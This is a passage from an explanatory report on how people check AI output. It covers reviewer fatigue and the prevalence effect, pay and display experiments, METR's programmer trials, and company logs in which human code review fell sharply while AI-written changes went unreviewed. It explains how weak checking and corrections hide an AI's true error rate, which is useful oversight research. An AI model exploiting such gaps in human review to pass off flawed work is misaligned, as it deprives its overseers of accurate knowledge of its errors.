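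Adding more people doesn't solve this. If each person misses 40% of the targets, independently of the others, a majority vote of three misses 35% and a vote of nine misses 27%. But if each misses 55%, a vote of three misses 57% and a vote of nine misses 62%. In the study, more judgements likewise reduced mistakes almost everywhere, except where individuals were already wrong more than half the time.

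The prevalence effect seems to arise because people become more reluctant to say that they have found something, not because they stop paying attention. Inattention should make them worse at telling targets from other items, but these people missed more targets and also raised fewer false alarms. Such reluctance can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of wrong answers suspicious, and 20% of correct ones. If half of all answers are wrong, a suspicious answer is wrong 80% of the time. If only 5% are wrong, it is wrong 17% of the time. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, she then does best to pass everything. She would misjudge 5% of answers that way, compared with 20% if she acted on every suspicion.

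If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a reviewer should still act on her suspicions. The prevalence effect is therefore most harmful when errors are rare and serious, such as a wrong dose in a doctor's note. A firm could try to counter it by telling reviewers that it doesn't mind false alarms, which costs far less than having them spend longer on each check.

The effect also has to outweigh the AI's improvement before the final output contains more errors. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer misses 20% of its errors, 2% of the final outputs are wrong. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, at most 1% of the final outputs are wrong, even if she misses every error. Smaller improvements are more easily outweighed. If the AI's error rate falls only from 10% to 8%, the final output gets worse once she misses more than 25% of the errors.

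None of the experiments with AI described here shows what people do when errors are as rare as 1%. The recruiters' two imperfect systems were wrong on 15% and 25% of applications, GPT-4o was wrong on 27% of statements, and the most accurate diagram generator was wrong 10% of the time. Short paid tasks are poorly suited to testing rarer errors. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time, about three-quarters of participants judging 30 statements would never see an error, and an hour is hardly long enough for them to get bored. An analyst who checks such a system's figures all year may go weeks between errors. She also isn't paid for each figure she gets right, unlike participants who earned 35 cents per correct answer.

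## Experiments on pay, accountability and easier checking

A firm that wants its analyst to find more of the AI's errors without replacing the AI can pay her more for correct reports, hold her accountable for them, or make the errors easier to see. Researchers have tried each of these, mostly in short online tasks. People responded to money, but some bonuses only made them work more slowly or appear to try harder. The largest effects came from displays that made errors obvious.

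### Paying for right answers

The clearest effect of pay appears in a maze experiment reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The 114 participants looked for the way out of large mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one exit, and about a quarter of its suggestions were wrong. Participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other.

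Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents a maze than when it was 1 cent. The estimated effect appears to be in log-odds. If so, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at 1 cent would accept about 28% at 50 cents. The bonus needed for this was large, since eight mazes at 50 cents come to $4, which is what the researchers usually paid for a whole 20-minute session.

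A bonus did much less in a more realistic task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind paid people by the hour to judge whether sentences written by a chatbot were accurate, and offered some of them an extra hour's pay for getting at least 80% right. On the sentences the AI fact-checker was least sure about, people with no AI help were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% with it. People who saw evidence the AI had found were 73.3% accurate without the bonus and 72.4% with it. A third group, who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, did slightly worse with the bonus. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the bonus slowed people down in all three groups.

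The bonus may have helped unassisted raters on the sentences that the AI misjudged, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. The increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of many comparisons. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's wrong verdict did clearly worse on those sentences than raters working alone.

One possible reason is that the bonus paid little for small improvements. Someone who judges 14 sentences an hour would reach the 80% mark in about 16% of hours if she is right 70% of the time, and in about 28% if she is right 75% of the time. The improvement is therefore worth only 12% of an hour's pay. Another reason may be that extra effort helps more in a maze, where anyone who traces the path carefully enough will find the exit, than in judging a sentence, where searching longer may not settle whether it is accurate. *When Thinking Pays Off*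 cites earlier work by Ho and colleagues, who found that performance pay improves quality only in tasks where more effort improves quality.

### Fining people for wrong answers

The Next Web slightly understated the effect of financial incentives when it reported that they barely helped people with bad AI advice. In the experiments it covered, from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". The table shows the results for people with access to AI advice.

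| Experiment | Money at stake | Requests for advice, out of 6 | Said "I don't know" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once | No | 5.44 | 1% | 10% |
| | Yes | 4.93 | 2% | 17% |
| Stakes repeated before each question | No | 5.27 | 2% | 11% |
| | Yes | 4.53 | 8% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | – | 1% | 7% |
| | Yes | – | 7% | 14% |

Money made people ask for advice a little less often and get more answers right. They still did much worse than people without AI, who got 33% right in the first experiment and 27% in the second with the same stakes. The researchers had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but none of the three experiments showed such a weakening.

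In the first experiment, participants with AI and money at stake lost an average of about 38 cents over six questions. They could have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" each time, but their average confidence was 74%. If they had been right that often, each answer would have earned them nearly 5 cents on average, so answering was sensible given what they believed. A larger fine would have given them a stronger reason to look for errors, but no evidence that the AI was almost always wrong.

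According to a summary by the marketing agency Winsome Marketing, 450 participants in an experiment in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* received immediate feedback on whether they were right, 20 cents for each correct answer and a lottery ticket. Faulty AI answers still lowered their accuracy. When the AI was right, people with access to it gained more from the incentives than people without it. The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't separate their effects.

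In an interview with PsyPost, Shaw also objected that simply showing people an AI answer in an experiment isn't the same as letting them decide whether and how to consult a live system. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, however, money raised accuracy by similar amounts whether people had to ask for the advice or saw it automatically.

### Paying people to work without the AI

A firm could instead pay for the effort itself. *When Thinking Pays Off* tested a bonus for people who solved a problem on their own instead of accepting the AI's answer. In the paper's model, people stop accepting a less accurate AI's answers to save work once the bonus reaches the cost of the effort divided by the chance of success. If solving a problem costs someone 2 pence in effort and she succeeds 80% of the time, the bonus needed is 2.5 pence.

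The 180 participants had five minutes to classify 30 distorted pictures. For each one, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or picked one of 16 themselves. The first group earned 6 pence per correct answer. The second and third groups earned 3 pence, plus a bonus for correct answers they had picked themselves. The second group could earn this bonus on every picture, and the third only on the half where the AI was least confident.

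| | No bonus | Bonus of 3p on every picture | Bonus of 6p where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct pictures in five minutes | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

(The last row multiplies the two above it.)

The bonuses changed people's behaviour far more than their performance. With a bonus on every picture, people chose to solve the picture but then entered the AI's label in 45% of choices, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of them may have reached the same answer independently, but several admitted that they had done it for the money. The targeted bonus reduced this behaviour to 32% of choices. It also increased mental strain and slowed people down, so they got fewer pictures right in the time available.

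Each difference in accuracy is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, in groups of 60 people, and differences that small often arise by chance. *When Thinking Pays Off* reports both as highly significant, but its test seems to count statistical weights as extra participants. The fall in acceptance is more than ten times as large and would be significant in an ordinary test. On pictures that people usually classify better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3% with the targeted bonus. This is the most promising result, but it could also be due to chance.

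People with the targeted bonus also accepted the AI's label less often on pictures where the AI was better than they were, 52% of the time instead of 73%. The paper calls this under-reliance. They did more work than they needed to, but their accuracy on those pictures rose from 81% to 87%.

### Having to justify a decision

In psychology, accountability usually means the pressure to justify a judgement or decision, as Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla explain in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. The analyst's manager could audit some of her reports or require a written reason for her decisions. An audit gives her much the same incentive as a spot check that affects her pay. Requiring a written reason also adds work, and its effect depends on which decisions it covers.

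The model in *When Thinking Pays Off* can show this, with invented numbers. Suppose the analyst gains 1 from a right answer, loses 1 from a wrong one, and spends 0.1 in effort on solving a problem herself. She will do so only if she is at least 5 percentage points more accurate than the AI. If she also has to write a note costing 0.1 whenever she departs from the AI's answer, the required advantage rises to 10 points. If she has to write the note when she accepts the AI's answer, it falls to zero. A firm that asks for reasons only when someone overrules the AI is therefore encouraging people to accept its mistakes. (The calculation assumes that the note takes real thought, because "the AI said so" costs nothing to write.)

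There is less experimental evidence on accountability than on pay. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used people's dislike of losses to raise the stakes of spotting fake reviews. This pressure improved people's use of the AI's advice under some conditions and worsened it under others. The experiment did not test the prospect of explaining oneself to a manager, which differs from the fear of losing something.

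There is better evidence that making people think about a decision affects it, even if nobody reviews their reasons. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation have long used them, for example as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who only saw explanations, but many found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

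Buçinca and colleagues reported the same trade-off in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Forcing measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but they mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the measures also made people accept fewer correct suggestions.

This side effect matters more when the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose a forcing measure cuts the share of wrong answers that people accept from 60% to 40%, and the share of correct answers they accept from 90% to 85%. Assume that people correct every wrong answer they reject and replace every correct answer they reject with a wrong one. Accuracy then rises by 2.5 percentage points if the AI is wrong 30% of the time, but falls by 2.5 points if it is wrong 10% of the time. At an AI error rate of 20%, the measure leaves accuracy unchanged.

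### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to make people think is to have them answer first. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures before they saw a language model's advice. Because the comparison group also answered first, the experiment compares ways of presenting the advice and can't show whether answering first helps.

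To answer first, the analyst would have to write the report herself, which is the work she delegated to avoid. Answering first makes more sense for short judgements. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, suggestions from a language model didn't make the work any faster. The suggestions made people more confident, and people adopted them so often that their labels came to resemble the model's. For similar work, a firm could hide the suggestions until people had answered, with little or no loss of time.

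It might also avoid misjudging its AI. In the same experiment, models scored much higher when the researchers graded them against labels from people who had seen AI suggestions than against labels from people who hadn't. A firm that grades its AI against labels from people who saw suggestions will underestimate the AI's error rate, and may then conclude that its staff need to check less.

### Making errors easier to see

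Vasconcelos and colleagues also made the AI's suggestions easier to check by highlighting its proposed path in some versions of the maze. When a suggestion was wrong, the path always crossed a wall, so people could find the error by following the line. The highlighting made people accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes. It made no clear difference in small and medium ones, probably because checking the path saved less work there.

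Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. In a version that turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. People evidently reject a wrong answer when they can see that it is wrong, but few AI systems can visibly mark their own errors.

The DeepMind experiments used explanations like those real systems produce. The table shows raters' accuracy on sentences where the AI had low confidence, split by whether the AI had judged the sentence correctly.

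| What raters saw | AI judgement correct | AI judgement wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The figure of 45% follows from the other numbers in its row.)

Only the evidence-only display raised overall accuracy significantly. Search results without selected quotes made no difference, and neither did a display in which the AI argued for both sides. All of the displays slowed down the raters, who seem to have spent longer reading the sources.

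If the percentages in the table stayed the same, showing people the AI's verdict would beat showing them only evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the firm would do better still to accept the verdict without asking anyone, so showing people the verdict is the best choice only in the narrow range between.

In a later round, with more practice, raters from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences without help, and the evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced their accuracy to 70.0%.

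Other displays make checking feel easier without revealing more errors. *HoT* (2025) reports an experiment in which 63 students judged answers to maths and reading questions. Highlights linked each answer to the facts it used. Students with highlights spent nearly 25% less time, but the highlights tended to make them believe the answer was right.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, when the display marked words the AI was uncertain about, people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations didn't increase agreement. People followed fewer links and did fewer web searches overall, but they still checked wrong answers more often than correct ones. They may have been saving effort where they thought it safe, or using the marks as a substitute for checking.

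### Is it better to pay more or to make checking cheaper?

The maze experiment allows the most direct comparison because it varied both pay and the highlighted path. The higher bonus reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by an estimated 0.93, and the highlighting reduced it by 2.47. If both estimates are in log-odds, the bonus would lower a 50% acceptance rate to 28%, and the highlighting would lower it to 8%. The bonus cost the researchers another 49 cents for each correct maze, while the highlighting cost almost nothing because they already knew where the AI had gone wrong. A firm would have to pay for a tool that finds evidence of the AI's errors.

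Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much participants valued easier checks. In medium mazes, people would give up about 2 cents more per maze for a highlighted path than for a written one. So even a small saving in effort can matter to people when a task pays only a few cents.

In Yin and colleagues' simple example of pay for accuracy, a tool that halves the cost of checking also halves the reward needed. For an effort of 0.8, expected pay per task falls from 3.84 to 1.92 if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and from 79.84 to 39.92 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The tool therefore saves the firm with the better AI about 20 times as much, as long as errors are costly enough for that firm to want this much checking. With planted errors, the tool saves only 0.32 at either error rate, because pay is already low.

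People responded less to pay than this model predicts. In the simple example, effort is proportional to the reward, so raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents should raise effort fiftyfold, or to its maximum if that is lower. But people also care about being right for its own sake, as the raters who worked for an hourly wage show. If someone already values a correct answer at 25 cents, the higher bonus raises her total reward from 26 to 75 cents, less than threefold.

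None of these experiments shows whether bonuses work less well when errors are rare, because none varied both pay and the AI's error rate. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, 40% of the low-confidence sentences and nearly all of the film questions. Incentive collapse implies that bonuses should work much less well when errors are rare. If the AI were wrong on 1% of the mazes, full checking would raise the expected payment from a 50-cent bonus by half a cent per maze, compared with about 12.5 cents in the experiment.

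Testing this would take many more people. To detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors found, researchers would need each group to see about 390 errors, even if every error counted as an independent observation. If each person did 30 tasks, that would take about 52 people per group at an AI error rate of 25%, and 1,300 at 1%.

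## Time records from field trials and software logs

Programming is the best place to look for hidden checking in real work, because programmers' tools log who wrote each piece of code, who approved it, how long that took and whether anyone later withdrew it. Researchers have also recorded programmers' screens. These records quantify some of the work that employers don't see, but most of them measure time or clicks, and people can spend time and click without checking anything.

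### Experienced programmers who got slower

The best-known trial ran from February to June 2025. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and had contributed to them for five years on average. Each listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry.

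The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). A programmer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI would therefore have guessed that it would take about 149 minutes without AI, when it would have taken about 100.

The programmers misjudged the difference that AI made, but they weren't bad at judging time in general. Their predictions correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, and the slowdown was almost the same whether the researchers measured it from the programmers' own time records or from the length of the screen recordings.

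The researchers labelled what the programmers were doing in the recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, or about 11 minutes and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task. They also spent time writing prompts. Compared with tasks where AI was not allowed, they spent a little more of their time doing nothing visible on the screen, and less of it writing code and looking things up.

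The 9% probably understates the time spent checking. Testing and debugging had a separate label, which may have included time spent running the AI's code to see whether it worked. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and the finished code doesn't show the time they spent on the rest. One reported wasting at least an hour on an AI solution before deleting it and starting again by hand. All the programmers said they had to modify the AI's code, and three-quarters said they read every line of it.

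The trial also timed only the person who did the task, so the 19% excludes the time of the other programmer who usually reviewed the finished work. The programmers who did the tasks spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after the review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

But a slower task isn't necessarily more burdensome. Some of the programmers found working with AI less effortful, others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If each minute with AI was at least 16% less tiring than a minute without it, 119 minutes with AI took no more effort than 100 minutes without it. The effort cost *c(e)* in the models includes strain as well as time, but the trial measured only time.

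Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from these programmers, who knew their projects unusually well. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers had more experience with. People writing something new or working on unfamiliar code might well have been faster with the same tools.

### What changed with newer tools

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then, many programmers were using AI systems that could work on a task unaided for some time. METR (2026) estimates that with AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Either group might therefore have gained nothing, but METR believes that programmers probably gained more than these estimates.

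The reason is that many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

The choice of tasks submitted to a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI reduces seven of them to 96 minutes each and the other three to 20 minutes each. If she submits only the first seven, the measured saving is 4%, but across all ten the saving is 27%.

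Time also became harder to record. Suppose a programmer spends 5 minutes instructing an AI system, which then works for 40 minutes, and she needs 10 minutes to review the result. The task would have taken her 45 minutes by hand. If she works on something else while the AI runs, she may record either 15 or 55 minutes for the task, so it appears to take either 67% less time than by hand or 22% more. METR reports that some participants had this difficulty. Even 15 minutes may be too low, because it leaves out the effort of remembering where she was each time she switches between tasks.

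METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person either always or never uses AI. Such trials would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but would make recruiting even harder, because half the participants would have to give up AI completely.

### Twice as many changes at one company

Company logs avoid this problem because they cover people working as they normally do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that it should use AI to double its programmers' productivity within a year. The chief chose to measure productivity by counting pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer proposes to add to the shared code. Another programmer normally reviews the changes before they are added.

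The data cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median size of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61.

AI doesn't account for all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Programmers gained about 12% when they started and more as they kept using it. The later gain is less certain, because those who used AI more may also have been busier for other reasons. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with people who hadn't started yet, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues consider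 these estimates too low, because the methods treat much of the sharp rise in early 2026 as a general trend.

Some of the extra output came from extra work. Programmers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers estimate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain. A firm that counted only pull requests per programmer would not notice either change.

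### How reviewers coped

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew by almost three-quarters, so a reviewer who read everything would have had to read roughly three and a half times as many lines.

Human reviewers didn't keep up, and the share of pull requests they reviewed at all fell from 89% to 68%. The share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed by software rose from 19% to 84%.

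The shares fell while the total number of pull requests grew, so the table converts the shares to counts. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had 310.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers together commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number merged or closed without any human review grew ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period. Nearly all of the additional reviews were approvals without comments.

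The logs suggest that reviewers checked less more because they ran out of time than because they trusted the AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than others, and got about 9% more comments. So reviewers seem to have cut back on reviewing all code, not AI-written code in particular. Towards the end of the period, though, about 90% of pull requests had the AI label, which left few others to compare them with.

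AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from their first human review to the final decision. That interval includes waiting time, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20% more time reading. If a reviewer comments at five in the afternoon and approves the corrected version at nine the next morning, the log records 16 hours, even if she spent ten minutes on it.

It is less clear whether AI-written code needs more rounds of correction. He and colleagues found no difference, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. The results may differ partly because He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change and compared each author only with their own work. AI-written changes at the company were larger than others, and larger changes tend to attract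 more attention.

The weaker review did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and in the weeks after adding AI-written code, programmers weren't more likely to fix bugs than to add new features. Perhaps the automatic reviewers caught what people would have caught, or many of the earlier human reviews had found little. But programmers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem, and security flaws or badly organised code can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

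### Reviews outside that company

This company gave its programmers unlimited AI tools, so it may not be typical. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by people with AI close without an explicit review. About two-thirds of these AI-assisted pull requests come from contributors who don't own the code they are changing, and they go through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. When people write code without AI, changes from non-owners take longer. This is worrying unless the AI-assisted changes were mostly trivial, because a project should look hardest at changes from the people who know its code least.

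When a pull request has no review, its author may still have read every line of the code before submitting it, as most of the programmers in METR's first trial said they did, but pull-request logs would not record that. A human comment in the logs also doesn't prove that someone checked the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes earlier research in which people who took part in reviews of AI-written code were often steering the AI, for example by telling it what to do next, instead of judging the code independently.

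Companies that sell programming tools publish more dramatic figures. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) cites data from one of them, Faros AI, which followed 22,000 programmers as their teams adopted AI. The median review took 441.5% longer, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani warns that Faros sells into this market. He doesn't say whether the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed merges or their share of all merges. If it is the number, and total merges rose by more than 31.3%, the unreviewed share fell.

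According to Osmani, Anthropic reports that its automatic code reviewer raised the share of the company's pull requests that got a substantive review from 16% to 54%. The increase counts reviews by the AI tool, so it doesn't show whether employees read more. The starting figure is more informative because it shows that, before the tool, about five in six pull requests did not get a substantive review, even at an AI company.

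### From code to finished software

If people can't check and assemble code as fast as AI writes it, a large increase in code should lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied records of when they began using AI. The researchers matched each of them with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, because many programmers who seemed not to use AI in the later year were probably using it privately.

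The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools. The first completes lines as a programmer types, the second edits code alongside her, and the third works on a task alone. A commit is a set of changes a programmer saves together, and a release is a version of the software she publishes for others to use.

| Measure of output | With AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
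| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A study would thus find a gain of 180% if it counted commits but 30% if it counted releases. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where new apps had become more common overall since mid-2025. Total use of new apps during the apps' first three months had not increased in any of them.

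Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what the AI produced at the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Suppose code and human effort matter equally at some stage. With that elasticity, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises the stage's output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

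The researchers didn't observe the human effort in this study, though. They inferred it from the falling numbers in the table, which could have other causes. AI tends to write long code, so some of the 17-fold increase in lines may be padding. Some programmers may also put more into each release instead of publishing more often. Finding users for an app is a problem too, and code review doesn't solve it. The data are consistent with a shortage of human checking, but they can't show how much of the gap it explains.

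Comparing different groups of people can make AI's effect on output look larger than it is. Osmani cites data from the analytics company GitClear in which people who use AI every day produce about four times as much as people who don't, but only about 12% more than they themselves produced a year earlier. Osmani attributes the difference between these figures to review work, but most of it could exist without any reviewing if the people who took up AI were already the most productive. That was the case at He and colleagues' company, where early users had made far more pull requests than their coworkers before they started using AI.

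### Counting the time for review and repair

The same problem arises when researchers compare AI with people task by task. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares AI models with human experts on the quality, speed and cost of their work, using realistic tasks from paid jobs. An AI system can finish in minutes what takes an expert hours, but that comparison leaves out the time spent reviewing and fixing the output.

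A simple way to count this is to assume that a person tries the AI once, reviews the output, and does the whole task by hand if the output fails:

expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − w) × time by hand

Here *w* is the share of outputs that are good enough to use. This makes the same pessimistic assumption about repair as Huang and colleagues' basic model. In an invented example, a market report takes the analyst 300 minutes by hand. The AI drafts one in 5 minutes, she needs 60 minutes to review it, and half of the drafts are good enough.

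| What the calculation includes | Minutes per report | Speed compared with 300 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| AI time only | 5 | 60 times |
| AI time and review | 65 | 4.6 times |
| AI time, review and redoing failed reports | 215 | 1.4 times |

When every step is counted, a faster AI saves little time. If it produced drafts instantly, the average time would fall only from 215 minutes to 210. Halving the review time would cut the average to 185 minutes, and raising the share of usable drafts from 50% to 75% would cut it to 140. If fewer than about 22% of drafts were usable, the analyst would finish sooner on average without the AI.

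The formula assumes that she recognises every bad draft. As with chains of AI steps, careless checking looks like higher productivity. If she misses one bad draft in five, her average time falls from 215 minutes to 185, but one report in ten is wrong. If she stopped reviewing altogether, she would seem to work 60 times as fast as by hand, but half of her reports would be wrong. Measuring productivity therefore requires measuring quality independently as well as counting review time.

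A time record also has to include the time of everyone who worked on the task. At the company He and colleagues studied, the target rewarded programmers for the pull requests they wrote, and the time their colleagues spent reviewing them didn't count against it. If the analyst's manager reviewed her drafts, her time sheet would show a few minutes per report, and his would show the rest of the time under a heading like "management".

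### When careful and careless work leave the same log

Logs of approvals and edits seem to come closer to measuring checking than time does. If people change an output only when they find an error in it, the share they change or reject is

p × D(e)

The error rate recorded in a log is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people find. Logs don't separate the two, so a firm can't tell from a low recorded rate whether the AI makes few errors or its staff aren't checking for them.

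| | Careful reviewer, good AI | Careless reviewer, worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Share of errors found | 80% | 20% |
| Outputs changed or rejected | 4% | 4% |
| Outputs still wrong | 1% | 16% |

Both reviewers approve 96% of what they see. A manager who knew only that would have no reason to prefer either, although the second sends out 16 times as many errors. A high rejection rate is more informative. In METR's first trial, programmers rejected more than 56% of the AI's suggestions, so if they rejected only faulty ones, the AI must have been wrong at least that often. But people also reject working code because they dislike its style or have thought of something better.

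Records of how often people interrupt an AI system or take over from it have the same weakness. Someone who interrupts often may be attentive or may have given poor instructions, while a person who never does may not be paying attention or may prefer to check the finished result line by line. A firm that asks people to approve every step will record far more approvals than one that has someone inspect only the final output, but the second firm's staff may well find more errors.

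A firm could separate the two causes by planting a few errors and measuring what share people corrected, but in code or a doctor's notes, somebody would then have to remove any errors they missed.

### How repairs make the AI look better

When people do find errors, their corrections can mislead the firm about how accurate its AI is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. In his example, the AI is right 66.7% of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final outputs are right. Anyone who judges the AI by the final outputs will overestimate its success rate by 35%. The rest of the paper relies mostly on simulations, but this result follows from the accuracy formula at the start of this report with *p* = 1/3 and *D* = 0.7.

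A firm that sees 90% of outputs succeed may wrongly decide that the AI no longer needs a reviewer. The share of wrong outputs would then rise from 10% to 33%. The AI can also get worse without anyone noticing. If its success rate fell from 67% to 50%, but the reviewer worked harder and caught 80% of the errors, 90% of outputs would still succeed, and the reviewer's greater fatigue would be the only sign of the decline.

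Azevedo recommends that firms judge an AI system by its uncorrected output. This is better, but the firm will still overestimate the AI if it learns of errors only from the reviewer. The reviewer finds 70% of the errors, so she leaves 76.7% of the drafts unchanged, and a log of first drafts would show a success rate of 76.7% instead of 66.7%. The logged rate would be even higher if she found fewer errors, reaching 100% if she found none.

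To find the true rate, someone else has to recheck a sample of the drafts she left alone. In this example, about 13% of them are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about 26 errors. The firm would need a far larger sample if the AI's errors were rare.

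## Surveys and reported failures

Few jobs leave records as detailed as a programmer's, so researchers who study hidden effort in other jobs mostly have to ask people about it. Self-reports can be badly wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Reported failures are another source of evidence, because a dispute with a client can reveal who should have checked the work.

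### What workers say about their effort

The most detailed survey is by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the AI assistant Copilot. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Almost three-quarters were under 35, and nearly all used ChatGPT. Each person described three real tasks, and 936 of these examples were usable.

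The researchers explained what they meant by thinking critically, with examples such as checking a piece of code, and then asked people whether they had done so for each task. People said yes for 59% of the tasks. They then rated whether AI had changed the effort of six kinds of thinking, from "much less effort" to "much more effort". The table groups their answers and leaves out tasks where they said the question didn't apply.

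| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Understanding and summarising | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

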